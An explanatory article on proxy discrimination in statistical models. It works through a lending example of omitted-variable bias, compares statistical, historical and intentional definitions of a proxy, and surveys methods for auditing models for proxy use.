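# Indirect unfairness through correlated features: how models disadvantage groups by proxy, and when that is acceptable

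## How can a model treat groups differently without being told who belongs to them?

Unfairness by proxy arises when a decision rule ignores a characteristic such as race or sex but still leaves one group worse off, because the rule uses other information that correlates with that characteristic. Banks, insurers, employers and hospitals use statistical models to estimate how likely a person is to repay a loan, make a claim or need care. Developers often withhold race and sex from these models, in part because the law restricts their use. Two people whose remaining records match will then get the same score, but scores can still differ between groups. People of different groups tend to live in different places, attend different schools and hold different jobs, and the model receives information of this kind.

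### Terms

A *feature* is a recorded fact about a person that the model takes as input, and the *target* is the outcome it is trained to predict, such as loan default. A *sensitive attribute* is a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, on which law or morality restricts decisions. A *blind model* does not receive the sensitive attribute as an input, so it has no *direct dependence* on it, meaning that changing only the attribute does not change the output. The model can still have *indirect dependence*, meaning that its output varies with the attribute only because other inputs do. Computer scientists call the hope that blindness is enough to make a model fair "fairness through unawareness". *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a review of the field, judges it generally insufficient because of indirect dependence.

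A *disparity* is a difference between groups in average prediction or in the rate of a decision. *Demographic parity* is the absence of such a difference. *Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint* (2025) adopts a stricter version, which requires the output to be statistically independent of the sensitive attribute, so that knowing a person's score doesn't help in guessing their group. The paper notes that perfect parity is often unattainable, and instead limits how far the output can depart from it.

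US law separates *disparate treatment*, in which a decision-maker treats people differently because of a sensitive attribute, from *disparate impact*, in which a neutral practice has unequal effects. The close counterparts in the UK and elsewhere are *direct* and *indirect discrimination*. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) gives lending by address as an example of disparate impact, because addresses vary with race and so loan decisions do too. Fagan's *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* explains that a lender may lawfully keep such a practice if it serves a legitimate business need that no practice with less unequal effects would meet.

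### A lender that sees only the district

Suppose a lender has applicants from two groups, A and B, equal in size. Its town contains a district D, where 20% of group A and 80% of group B live. Write x = 1 for a resident of D and s = 1 for a member of group B, with 0 otherwise. The true default rate is

0.05 + 0.05x + 0.10s

so living in D goes with 5 extra defaults per hundred loans, and belonging to B goes with 10.

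The lender's developers leave out s and fit a blind model on the district alone. The best prediction such a model can make is the average default rate of each area. Of every hundred applicants from D, 20 are from A and default at a rate of 0.10, while 80 are from B and default at 0.20, so the average is 0.18. Outside D the proportions are reversed. There, 80 applicants are from A and default at 0.05, while 20 are from B and default at 0.15, so the average is 0.07. The model's coefficient on the district is the difference between the two averages, 0.11, although within each group the default rate is only 0.05 higher in D than outside it.

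Members of A get an average prediction of 0.092 and members of B an average of 0.158, a gap of 0.066. If the coefficient on living in D were 0.05, the gap would be 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.030, because the share of members who live in D is 60 percentage points higher for B than for A. The other 0.036 comes from the district acting as a proxy for the group.

| Applicants | Share of all applicants | True default rate | Blind model's prediction | Error |
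|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, outside D | 40% | 0.05 | 0.07 | +0.02 |
| A, in D | 10% | 0.10 | 0.18 | +0.08 |
| B, outside D | 10% | 0.15 | 0.07 | −0.08 |
| B, in D | 40% | 0.20 | 0.18 | −0.02 |

The model makes its largest errors on people who live apart from most of their group. A member of A in district D has a true risk of 0.10 but gets a score of 0.18 because the neighbours' risk is higher. A member of B outside D has a true risk of 0.15 but gets a score of 0.07.

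Whether the blind model overcharges group B depends on the benchmark, and people who disagree about blind models are sometimes just using different benchmarks. Measured against actual default rates, the model scores every member of A too high and every member of B too low. The true average default rates are 0.06 for A and 0.19 for B, a gap of 0.13, and the model roughly halves that gap, so B benefits. But if the lender should not charge for group membership at all, the right comparison is with the gap of 0.030 that the district's own relation to default would produce, and the blind model more than doubles that.

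Decisions can also be far more unequal than scores. If the lender refuses everyone with a score above 0.12, it accepts 80% of A and 20% of B. A lender that knew everyone's true risk and used the same cut-off would accept all of A and none of B.

### The general rule

The example follows a rule that statisticians have long known as omitted-variable bias, and *A statistical framework for fair predictive algorithms* (2016) applies that name to the case of a missing sensitive attribute. Let the target be

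y = a + bx + gs + noise

where b is the feature's own relation to the target, g is the effect of the sensitive attribute, and the noise is unrelated to both x and s. The usual fitting method, least squares, gives a model with x alone the slope Cov(x, y) / Var(x), the covariance of feature and target divided by the variance of the feature. Substituting the formula for y turns the covariance into b·Var(x) + g·Cov(x, s). Dividing by Var(x) leaves

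fitted coefficient = b + g·d, where d = Cov(x, s) / Var(x)

and d is the slope from regressing s on x. With a yes-or-no feature like the district, d is just the share of group B inside D minus its share outside, 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The fitted coefficient is then 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.11, as before.

Žliobaitė (2017), in *Fairness-aware machine learning*, points out that the extra term in this formula disappears only if g is zero or the feature is unrelated to the attribute, and that collecting more records does not shrink it, because it is not a sampling error. In her invented society, employers pay 1,000 plus 100 for each year of education, less 500 for immigrants, who also tend to have less schooling. A model fitted to education alone on her ten records recommends 602 plus 128 per year of education. On average, it recommends about 333 more for natives than for immigrants, while the difference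 in schooling, at 100 a year, would account for 260. Žliobaitė concludes that dropping the attribute is likely to amplify discrimination. That holds if the recommendations are compared with pay based only on education, but the model narrows the gap in her records, where natives earn 760 more on average.

With several features, each feature's coefficient shifts by g times that feature's weight in the best linear prediction of s from all the features. The blind model therefore gives the same output as a fully informed model that uses a guess at the person's group in place of the group itself. In the lending example, the guess is 0.2 + 0.6x, the probability that an applicant from a given area belongs to B. Substituting this guess for s in the fully informed model gives 0.07 + 0.11x, which is the blind model. Minimising prediction error produces the guess even if no developer asks for it.

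In the extreme case, a feature has no relation of its own to the target, so b is zero. Fagan describes a bank whose model predicts default perfectly from two facts, a change of surname and the number of joint bank accounts. When a statistician adds marital status to the model, both facts lose all their predictive power, because they predicted default only through their association with divorce. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) reports that some researchers define a proxy by this kind of change in coefficients, though there are competing definitions.

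### What the group effect stands for

The 0.10 attached to group B in the example is the difference in default that remains after accounting for district. It is not evidence that belonging to B causes anyone to default. *The Input Fallacy* (Gillis 2022), a study of algorithmic credit pricing, points out that race may predict default because it correlates with things the lender cannot observe, such as wealth or access to credit. US lenders contributed to these differences by long excluding racial minorities, in part through redlining, the practice of marking down whole neighbourhoods. Federal appraisal maps gave the lowest rating to areas with even a small Black population. A model fitted to today's defaults can pick up the results of that exclusion as a group effect, and then attach part of it to the district.

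If the whole effect arises because the data omit wealth, better data should help. A lender that could observe savings directly would gain less from guessing the applicant's group, and the model would put less excess weight on the district. Gillis contrasts this case with attributes that themselves affect the target. Age may affect future income, and so may sex or race where employers discriminate. In these cases, richer data only make the attribute easier to infer, so accurate prediction still conflicts with a legal ban on using the attribute.

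### Why deleting one feature seldom helps

The lender in the example could delete the district. Every applicant would then get a score of 0.125, which would close the gap but leave the lender unable to tell applicants apart. Real lenders have many more features, and disputes tend to focus on a few conspicuous ones. *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (Pope and Sydnor, 2011) names zip codes and credit scores. Removing one of these usually leaves much of the same information in the remaining features.

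Many features that each correlate weakly with group membership can together predict it well. The textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022) illustrates this with browsing histories. When it was written, visiting pinterest.com was slightly correlated with being female in the United States. One visit was far too weak a signal to identify anyone's sex, but a long history contains many such signals. Suppose each feature follows a bell curve in two groups of equal size, with the group averages a fifth of a standard deviation apart, and the features are independent within each group. One feature then assigns people to the right group 54% of the time, a hundred together 84%, and four hundred about 98%. Because real features overlap, accuracy rises more slowly in practice.

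Ordinary loan files contain enough information to predict attributes that have been removed from them. Using mortgage applications from the Boston area, Gillis removed one attribute at a time and predicted it from the remaining variables. Gillis measured accuracy by the area under the curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the attribute gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. A value of 0.5 means pure guessing, and 1 means perfect separation. The value was 0.84 for being above the area's median age and 0.90 for marital status. Because the variables were mostly traditional lending ones, Gillis regards these figures as a lower bound on what newer kinds of data would allow.

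A model can sometimes treat groups differently on the basis of one or two details that correlate with membership, such as a person's name or university. *STRATA* (2025) presents a model that infers race and ethnicity from a person's name and the census area of their address, intended for checking lenders' compliance with the law. It was right for 88.8% of 981,288 voter records, and the location data contributed only 2.8 percentage points of that. However, it labelled 17.8% of non-White people as White, so the overall accuracy overstates how well it identifies them. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) tested language models that set interest rates for invented applicants. When it replaced the mention of race with the name of a university, either Brigham Young or the historically Black Howard University, large differences in the rates remained.

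Barocas and colleagues use the term "redundant encoding" for information in a large dataset that duplicates a sensitive attribute. If a developer deletes a sensitive attribute that the original model used, retraining will tend to produce an essentially equivalent model that uses the other features instead. They allow an exception for small sets of features chosen to be roughly independent of one another, which may not contain a good substitute.

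A model may not rely on group membership even when its data would allow it to reconstruct it. By the formula above, even a perfect guess at the group changes nothing if g is zero. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) studied US mortgages and separated two ways in which machine learning might change predictions by race. The first, which they call "triangulation", is recovering an excluded characteristic from the permitted ones. The second is flexibility. A model that can fit curves and combinations captures more of how income or debt relates to default, and this finer fit may raise predicted risk for one group more than another without any guess at who belongs to it. They found unequal effects, which their summary for VoxEU attributes mainly to flexibility. This is one market and one set of data, but it is good reason not to assume that every racial disparity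 in a model that isn't given race comes from the model inferring it.

### When the target is the problem

The lender's target was sound because it wanted to predict default and had records of who defaulted. A blind model can also go wrong because its developers chose a poor target. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used US health algorithm that predicted patients' medical costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. The algorithm excluded race, but Black patients cost less to treat than equally ill White patients. Correcting for this would have raised the Black share of patients it automatically selected for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

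The cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups, so omitted-variable bias does not explain that result. Adding race as an input would have made the algorithm better at predicting cost, which was the wrong target.

The two faults can also combine. If loan officers have turned down one group more often than its creditworthiness justified, and developers train a model on those decisions, the target contains the officers' prejudice. *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions* (2024) warns that a model that isn't given group membership may then use location or property type to match the biased decisions more closely. In the notation above, g is the officers' bias, and the new model learns it through the features.

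*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) shows that a model can respond to signs of an applicant's gender even when the ratings it was trained on are unbiased, if the data leave out something relevant that differs by gender. The paper uses public service as an example. If women do more of it and the features do not record it, the model will use other features that vary with gender in its place. A developer who finds such a response cannot tell from the scores alone whether past assessors were unfair to one sex or the data lack a relevant feature.

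## When does a correlated feature count as a proxy?

### Capacity and use

In the lending example, an applicant's district reveals something about their group, and the blind model relies on the district when it scores people. Computer scientists treat these as separate facts. *Proxy capacity* is how well someone could recover the sensitive attribute from a feature, and *proxy use* is how much a feature with that capacity moves the model's output. One measure of the district's capacity is that guessing B for every resident of D and A for everyone else would be right 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The model's use of the district is the 0.11 that living in D adds to an applicant's score.

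A model need not use everything that can be inferred from its inputs. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of photographs of faces. A modern model could probably infer skin colour from them, but a system trained on those photographs doesn't necessarily use skin colour to anyone's disadvantage.

From the outside, it can be hard to tell whether a model uses a proxy. Datta and colleagues imagine several banks that receive applications from two mostly White postcodes and two mostly Black ones. One bank lends only in the White postcodes, so in effect it infers race and acts on it. A second lends in one White postcode and one Black postcode. It could infer applicants' race from the same data, but its rule does not. A third favours the White postcodes and disguises this by also making offers to people who have shown little interest in a loan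 and will probably turn it down. Its offers, like the second bank's, show no association with race, so comparing approval rates cannot distinguish the two.

For this reason, Datta and colleagues define proxy use by the steps inside a model. A model uses a proxy if the result of some intermediate step matches the sensitive attribute and affects the output. To match, the result and the attribute must each predict the other. Otherwise the bank that lends in one postcode of each kind would count as using a proxy, because a full postcode predicts race. The bank's rule only checks whether the applicant lives in one of the two chosen areas, and the answer does not predict race.

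In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, a comparison of existing definitions, Michael Tschantz points out an odd result of the two-way condition. At a gym with separate changing rooms for men and women, a locker number reveals its user's sex, but a person's sex does not reveal their locker number. Under this condition, the changing room is therefore a proxy for sex but the locker number is not, even though one can work out the room from the number.

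A proxy can also be a combination of features. Weerts and colleagues describe a school that once admitted only boys and now admits both sexes. Attendance alone may reveal little about a person's sex, but attendance combined with being above a certain age can show that the person is male.

### Why capacity and use are not enough

Nearly every feature has some capacity, but how much depends on the population in which one measures it. Tschantz imagines a hiring tool marketed worldwide but used mostly in Atlanta. One of its features correlates strongly with race in the United States and in Atlanta, but not in Georgia or worldwide. It is unclear which of these populations one should use to judge whether the feature is a proxy. Capacity also depends on the model's other inputs. For example, the language people speak at home predicts whether they are immigrants much better when combined with the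 country they live in. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) proposes a way to measure capacity but still lists the choice of measure as an open problem.

A feature can have both capacity and a large effect on the output without being a proxy in any troubling sense. Tschantz's example is a model that predicts who will get sickle cell anaemia from a genetic test for the variant that causes it. The variant is associated with race, so the test has some capacity to reveal race, and the prediction depends heavily on the test. But the model uses the test because the variant causes the disease, so it would be strange to call the test a stand-in for race.

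Tschantz therefore distinguishes a further relationship, "capacity induced" use, in which the model uses a feature because it can stand in for the attribute. The sickle cell test does not meet this condition. The lender's district meets it in part, since 0.06 of its 0.11 coefficient is present only because the district correlates with the group.

A model can use a correlated feature as a proxy even when developers also give it the sensitive attribute. Some fitting methods, such as ridge regression, spread weight over all the features that help with prediction, so they may put weight on both.

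### The same cases under different definitions

If the reason for using a feature matters, a definition has to specify which reasons count. The law professor Deborah Hellman sorts existing answers into statistical, historical and intentional ones in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, a draft of October 2025. She tests them on hypothetical cases, including these:

- The law forbids a life insurer to use genetic information. Its model takes as an input whether a person belongs to a Facebook support group for people with a particular genetic disease.
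- A bank's model does not receive race but uses postcodes to predict repayment. As a result, the bank disproportionately turns away Black and Latino applicants.
- A college may not consider race in admissions. It gives preference to applicants who would be the first in their families to graduate, in order to admit more Black and Latino students.

**The statistical definition.** The legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, define proxy discrimination by why a feature is predictive. As Hellman reads them, a feature is a proxy if it predicts the target only because it correlates with the sensitive attribute. Once the model includes the attribute, the feature should stop helping, as the surname changes and joint accounts did in Fagan's bank example. In Prince and Schwarcz's support group example, membership predicts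 insurance claims because members tend to have the genetic predisposition. An insurer that already had everyone's genetic results would learn little or nothing more from membership.

Weerts and colleagues restate the definition in terms of causes. The attribute must affect the target, directly or through something the data leave out. For example, women tend to drive more safely than men. A car insurer with no direct measure of careful driving may therefore find that part-time work predicts fewer claims, because part-time work is a sign of gender. They contrast this with a hiring model that judges applicants by their vocabulary. Suppose education widens people's vocabulary and makes them less likely to be religious. The model will then tend to mark down religious applicants, but vocabulary predicts their qualifications because of education, not religion. Prince and Schwarcz would not call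 this proxy discrimination, although it could still be indirect discrimination of a more general kind.

Hellman objects that the definition does not cover the bank's use of postcodes. Postcodes correlate with wealth and income as well as race, so they would still predict repayment even if the model included race. Her objection works if a proxy's usefulness must come *only* from its correlation with race. But Tschantz quotes a passage in which Prince and Schwarcz require only that usefulness derive "at least in part" from a practice's unequal effect. In the lending example, the district has its own relation to default, so it is not a proxy on the strict reading. It is one on the looser reading, because slightly more than half of its weight comes from standing in for the group. The looser reading seems better to me, or at least closer to what worries people about postcodes, but it makes being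 a proxy a matter of degree and counts a great many features as proxies.

Whether the college's preference for first-generation applicants is a proxy for race depends on the college's goal. If the goal is to predict who will graduate, first-generation status may well be informative among applicants of the same race, and then it is not a proxy on the strict reading. If the goal is a more racially diverse class, the preference is useful because first-generation status correlates with race, so it is a proxy.

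**The historical definition.** In *The Hard Proxy Problem* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025), the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson argues that a feature is a proxy for a group only if past discrimination against that group explains why the feature picks out the people it does. Hellman quotes her as calling the usual focus on correlation "a red herring". Johnson's earlier paper, *Algorithmic Bias*, dealt instead with the practical difficulty that a zip code can take the place of race.

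Johnson's subtitle, "Proxies aren't intentional, they're intentional", plays on two meanings of "intentional". A feature can be a proxy without anyone choosing it deliberately, but it has to be *about* the group, which is the sense used in philosophy of mind. An abstract of an earlier talk, published by York University's news site YFile, connects this to anti-individualism, the view that what a thought or symbol represents depends partly on its surroundings and history. On this view, a postcode could represent race inside a model even if neither the model nor its developers ever recorded anyone's race. Johnson accepts that an algorithm can also come to represent the sensitive attribute explicitly, but she regards that as ordinary discrimination.

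On this theory, a proxy need not correlate with the attribute today. Suppose appraisers once marked down a neighbourhood because Black families lived there, and decades without investment left its residents poor. If the neighbourhood's racial mix now matches the city's, its postcode no longer helps predict a resident's race. A bank that refuses loans there could still be using a proxy for race, because discrimination explains why the postcode predicts default. Hellman had earlier proposed, and then criticised, a version that requires a present correlation as well as the history. That version would not count this postcode as a proxy, since Black applicants are no more likely than others to be refused.

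The historical definition covers the bank's case well. It probably excludes the insurer's, because people with a genetic predisposition to disease would want to share their experiences even in a society that had never discriminated against them. It may partly cover the college's. Past discrimination can help explain why an applicant's parents did not graduate, but the preference also goes to White applicants whose parents did not graduate for unrelated reasons.

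The **intentional definition**, used in US constitutional law, depends on why the decision-maker chose the feature. Hellman takes it from *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), which concerned a Massachusetts law that gave veterans a lifelong preference for state civil service jobs. At the time, the military excluded women from most positions, and 97.7% of veterans were men. The Supreme Court held that the law would count as disparate treatment by sex only if legislators had adopted it "because of" its adverse effect on women, not merely in spite of that effect.

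By this standard, neither the insurer nor the bank uses a proxy, since nobody chose the support group or the postcodes to reach people with the sensitive attribute. Models would rarely use proxies unless someone told them to. The college did choose its preference with race in mind. However, Hellman notes that US law requires intention but doesn't clearly treat it as sufficient, and lawyers disagree about policies like the college's.

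Intention is also hard to separate from knowledge. Tschantz quotes the legal scholars Alexander and Cole, who consider a school that does not know its policy works through a correlation with race. They argue that once the school finds out, continuing the policy is morally very close to adopting it knowingly. A bank is in much the same position if an audit shows that its model uses postcodes in this way and it keeps them. Westreich and Grimmelmann, whom Tschantz also quotes, warn that if liability depends on what employers know about their models, employers have a reason not to examine them.

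| Case | Statistical | Historical | Intentional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer and support group | Proxy | Probably not | Not a proxy |
| Bank and postcodes | Not on the strict reading, partly on the looser one | Proxy | Not a proxy |
| College and first-generation status | Depends on the target | Possibly in part | Proxy, if intention is sufficient |

Tschantz doesn't think any one definition is correct and treats "proxy discrimination" as a name for a cluster of related concerns. Tschantz thinks a researcher who tries to define it precisely and eliminate it will either end up with an artificially narrow concept or have to forbid almost all classification. Datta and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by using their method only to find proxy use and leaving a human expert to make the moral judgment about whether each instance is acceptable. They note, for instance, that US law does not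 treat voluntary attributes such as hairstyle as proxies, even when these correlate strongly with race.

### What the word is for

Hellman doesn't think we can choose between the definitions by asking which one describes proxies correctly. People use "proxy" in all these senses, and the word doesn't have to match any particular object in the world. She thinks people usually want to know whether to treat a decision based on the feature *as if* it were based on the sensitive attribute. Someone could agree that being a veteran was a proxy for sex in 1979, in the sense that the two were strongly correlated, and still deny that Massachusetts should have had to defend its law as if it had mentioned sex.

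If a feature is a proxy in this second sense, the decision-maker has to justify using it to the same high standard as using the attribute itself. Some decisions will meet that standard, so using such a proxy is not necessarily wrong.

This approach also makes it less urgent to define the sensitive attributes. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, for example, describes race as something that powerful institutions produced by giving political meaning to certain variables, which makes it harder to separate race from its correlates. Hellman's own example is an employer who refuses to hire wheelchair users. Using a wheelchair might be a proxy for disability or part of what disability is, but the employer has to justify the refusal to the same standard either way.

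Hellman criticises Johnson for mixing the two senses. Johnson sets out to describe when a feature is about a group, but she chooses her examples partly by whether they feel "morally dubious", assuming that if a case feels wrong, the feature must have a robust explanatory connection to the group. Hellman replies that the intuition may instead depend on whether the feature *deserves the same treatment* as the attribute, which is a moral question. Johnson says that the heuristic is fallible, but defends it on the ground that people's intuitions are strongest in such cases. I don't think the objection is decisive, because a fallible way of finding examples does not make the resulting theory false. Hellman also allows that Johnson may have an answer to it. The support group is a more awkward problem for Johnson, because many people would find the insurer's practice dubious. By her heuristic it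 should therefore involve a proxy, but her theory appears to exclude it.

### Reasons, causes and the point of protection

Hellman argues that the right definition of a proxy depends on the context, using voting as an example. A club member who cannot attend a meeting may appoint another member to vote as a proxy. The appointment makes that member a proxy, whether or not the two are alike or tend to agree. If the rules let the club's president pick the substitute, and the absent member had no say in how that person voted, the substitute would still be a proxy under the rules. But the arrangement would defeat the purpose of voting, which Hellman takes to be the exercise of a person's autonomy. Similarly, she thinks that deciding which features to treat like protected attributes requires knowing what discrimination is and why those attributes have special protection.

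Hellman starts from the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's definition, on which discriminating against people means treating them worse than others because they have, or seem to have, some feature. The dispute is about what "because" means. She imagines an employer, Jack, who consciously rejects race as a consideration but unconsciously sees a Black applicant, Jamal, as less qualified because of his race, and so hires a White applicant instead. Jack does not discriminate by race on the *reasons* view, because he does not take race as a reason, but he does on the *causes* view, because Jamal's race affected the decision. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) reports that social scientists, computer scientists and US courts all rely on some form of the causal idea.

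The reasons view is compatible only with the intentional definition. A model has no reasons in the relevant sense, so it can discriminate by proxy only if a person directs it to. Hellman leaves open whether some algorithmic processes are similar enough to acting for a reason that they should count as doing so, and Tschantz mentions research that tries to assign intentions to algorithms.

The causes view counts many more features as proxies. Race can affect income through employer discrimination or worse schooling, and income affects whether people repay loans, so even income could be a proxy for race. Hellman thinks the statistical, historical and intentional definitions are compatible with this view. That seems right for the versions set out above, but not for the simpler idea that any correlated feature is a proxy. In the vocabulary example, religion and vocabulary correlate because education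 affects both, but religion is not a cause of the hiring decision.

Because the causes view excludes so little, what counts as a proxy depends mostly on why some attributes have special protection. Hellman's answer is that treating people differently by race or sex is more likely to demean them than treating them differently by, for example, the first letter of their surname. She therefore counts a feature as a proxy if the attribute is causally connected to it and using the feature expresses something similar to using the attribute.

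Her clearest example is a hiring model that marks down graduates of Wellesley and Smith, two women's colleges. Most people know Wellesley as a women's college, so excluding its graduates expresses much the same thing as excluding women. Postcodes in lending are a less clear case, but she thinks they are plausibly a proxy for race because people associate their use with its racial history. Unlike Johnson, she thinks this history matters only through the meaning it gives the practice today. She does not count first-generation status as a proxy for race, since she thinks a college's preference based on it is much less likely to demean anyone than one based on race. The college's intention makes no special difference.

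This account is harder to apply to rules that nobody sees. Alexander and Cole observe that proxy discrimination is often too covert to reinforce negative attitudes towards a group. A model's weight on an obscure combination of features is about as covert as a rule can be, and it is unclear what that weight expresses, or to whom.

Other accounts of why discrimination is wrong give different results. In *Learning to Discriminate*, Davies and Douglas consider a criminal sentencing tool that does not receive race but learns a perfect proxy for it while predicting reoffending. They argue that on some of these accounts, using this tool would probably be more wrong than using a traditional one that contains an imperfect proxy.

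Hellman does not apply her test to the support group, and in that case the purpose of the protection may matter more than what the insurer's practice expresses. Prince and Schwarcz name several goals of anti-discrimination law, including sharing risk across society and not discouraging valuable behaviour. If the ban on genetic information exists to share the cost of inherited disease, charging members of the support group more defeats that purpose much as charging people more because of their test results would. The higher charge also gives people with the disease a reason not to join the group.

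## How can an auditor find proxies in the data or inside a model?

If the lender provides only its data, an auditor can measure each feature's proxy capacity. To find proxy use, the auditor also has to run the model on chosen inputs or read its code.

### With the data alone

The simplest check is to measure each feature's association with the sensitive attribute, usually with correlation or mutual information, which is the average amount that learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Nirek Sharma's *Now You See Me Now You Don't* cites interviews in which staff at lending institutions described keeping "green and yellow and red lists for variables" but complained that regulators give them no concrete thresholds.

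Both measures average over everyone in the data, so a feature that reveals the group of only a few people can still get a low score. Suppose 20% of 10,000 applicants belong to a minority, and 100 applicants belong to a certain club. If 92 of those 100 are from the minority, club membership is strong evidence of minority status. Yet the correlation between the two is only 0.18, because knowing that the other 9,900 applicants are not members helps very little in predicting their group. A flexible model can still learn to treat the 100 members differently.

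Sharma's test therefore looks only at a feature's most revealing region, which may be a single category or a band of numerical values. It flags the feature if the group's share of the people in that region reaches a threshold

T = Bp / (1 − p + Bp)

where p is the group's share of all applicants and B is the required strength of evidence. B says how many times more common the region must be among members of the group than among everyone else. The formula is Bayes' rule. The odds that a random applicant belongs to the group are p / (1 − p), evidence of strength B multiplies those odds by B, and T is the result converted back to a share.

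| Group's share of applicants | T when B = 3 | T when B = 19 | B needed to reach a flat 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8% | 37% | 614 |
| 20% | 43% | 83% | 76 |
| 50% | 75% | 95% | 19 |
| 80% | 92% | 99% | 4.75 |

The last column shows why Sharma does not use one cut-off for every group. If a lender flagged only regions where 95% of people belonged to the group, a feature would need evidence of strength 614 to count as a proxy for a group that makes up 3% of applicants, but a strength of less than 5 would be enough for a group that makes up 80%.

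In the lending example, 80% of the residents of district D belong to group B, which makes up half of all applicants, so the district's evidence has a strength of 4. The test flags the district when the required strength is 3 and passes it when the required strength is 19. Sharma uses both values in different illustrations. He gives lenders a lot of discretion to choose the value, and suggests they look for reference points in features that reviewers have already accepted, such as credit scores. Sharma works for Upstart, a lending marketplace that funded the research and has patent applications pending on the methods.

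His simulations support the case against averages. When he hid the group information in a narrow range of a numerical feature's values, the group's share in the most revealing tenth of the records reached 0.91, while the correlation stayed at 0.02. He also tried the test on the Adult dataset, a standard set of about 48,000 US census records that researchers use to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The test identified "husband" and "wife", two values in the family relationship field, as proxies for male and female. Mutual information did worse with countries of birth. It rated "United States" as a stronger indicator of being Asian or Pacific Islander than China, India or Vietnam, because a value that covers most of the population contributes more to an average than a rare one.

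The auditor still has to decide how small a region can be. If a region can contain a single person, that person's group makes up 100% of it, and every feature fails the test. The test also checks one feature at a time, so it will miss features that reveal the group only in combination.

### By running the model

A feature can fail Sharma's test even if the model doesn't use it. An auditor who can run the model but not see inside it can change the inputs and observe how the outputs change. The standard method replaces one input with random values and measures how much accuracy falls, so randomizing race has no effect on a model that doesn't take race as an input.

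*Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (Adler, Falk and colleagues, 2016) instead removes the attribute's traces from all the other features. To remove sex from income, for example, the auditor ranks men and women separately. A man at the 70th percentile of men's incomes and a woman at the 70th percentile of women's both get the income halfway between theirs. Income then has the same distribution for both sexes and no longer helps predict a person's sex, but people keep their rank within their own group. For categorical features, the auditor reassigns as few people as possible to give each group the same share in every category. The auditor then runs the original model on the altered records, without retraining it, and measures the attribute's indirect influence by the loss of accuracy.

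In the lending example, this would move 30 of every 100 members of A into district D and 30 of every 100 members of B out of it, so that half of each group appeared to live there. The blind model's average squared error, measured against applicants' true risk, would rise from 0.0016 to about 0.0066. But a model that gave the district only its own weight of 0.05 would also lose accuracy, because many applicants would appear to live in the wrong district. A lender can therefore learn from the audit that its model depends on information that varies with the group, but not how much of that information the model uses as a stand-in for the group.

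Adler and colleagues tested the method on invented records with three features, in which the first was a number, the second was its double and the third was its negative. A decision tree trained on these records used only the first feature and was always right. An audit of direct influence found that the other two had no influence. When Adler and colleagues used their method to remove either of those two, accuracy fell to 53%, close to guessing.

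Accuracy is a poor measure if the model was already inaccurate. On a set of 1,000 German credit records, the results were so noisy that the ranking of features looked arbitrary. Adler and colleagues then compared the model's outputs with its outputs before the features were altered, instead of with the true outcomes, and got a much more stable ranking. This also seems the better measure for a fairness audit, since a model can change its decisions about many people without becoming less accurate overall. The procedure alters features one at a time, so combinations of them may still reveal the attribute.

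*Disentangling Influence* (Marx, Phillips and colleagues, 2019) handles combinations of features by training three neural networks. The first compresses each person's record into a short code. The second rebuilds the record from the code and the person's sex, or whatever attribute the auditor is studying. The third predicts the person's sex from the code alone, and the first is trained to make those predictions fail. If this works, the code contains no information about sex, and the second network can get that information only from its separate input.

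The auditor then connects the second network to the model under audit. Changing the input for sex changes every rebuilt feature that varies with sex, and the model makes its prediction from the changed features. This turns the indirect influence of sex into a direct one, which existing tools can measure. Marx and colleagues use Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its inputs and give a separate figure for each person. An auditor could therefore check whether sex affected a particular applicant's score. Repeating the audit for other features also shows which of them carry the same information as something the model uses.

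On the Adult data, the method found substantially more influence from sex than a direct audit did. The result is plausible, but nobody knows the correct figure for that model. The method did less well in a test where the correct answer was known. Marx and colleagues trained a model to recognise hearts among images of simple shapes, and it was right 97% of the time. The audit correctly ranked shape as the most important factor but gave it only a small influence. Marx and colleagues suggest this happened because the rebuilt images were imperfect and the model was sensitive to the errors.

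They recommend reporting such errors with every audit. One measure is how well the third network can still guess the attribute. If it can, the result may miss some of the attribute's influence. On the Adult data, this was a problem for some rare values, which averages also tend to miss.

### By reading the model

Datta and colleagues need the model's code because they define proxy use by the model's intermediate steps. Their algorithm calculates two numbers for every expression in the program. The first is the association between the expression's result and the sensitive attribute, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if each can be perfectly predicted from the other. The second is the expression's influence, which is how often the final decision changes when the expression's result for one person is replaced with its result for another person chosen at random. The algorithm flags an expression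 if both numbers exceed their thresholds.

Suppose the lender in the example refuses everyone who lives in D. The step that checks the district has an influence of 0.5, since half of all random replacements would change the decision. Its association with the group is only 0.16, even though the district predicts a person's group correctly 80% of the time. A low association score can therefore represent a fairly strong proxy.

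Datta and colleagues tested decision trees on three datasets:

- On the Adult data, they removed gender before training. The first step of the resulting tree checked relationship status, and the algorithm flagged it as both associated with gender and influential.
- On data about 125 applicants for credit in Japan, the tree's decisions had an association of just 0.005 with gender, but its first step, which checked whether the applicant was jobless, had an association of 0.020. They note that a lender might be able to justify that step as a business necessity.
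- The third dataset came from *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a US Supreme Court case about promotion exams for 118 firefighters in New Haven. The promotion rule as a whole had an association of 0.044 with race. The parts of it that dealt with lieutenants and captains had associations of 0.051 and 0.060.

Datta and colleagues argue that the difference between the parts and the whole shows what the firefighters' dispute was about. But the difference is small and involves few people, so the Adult result is more convincing.

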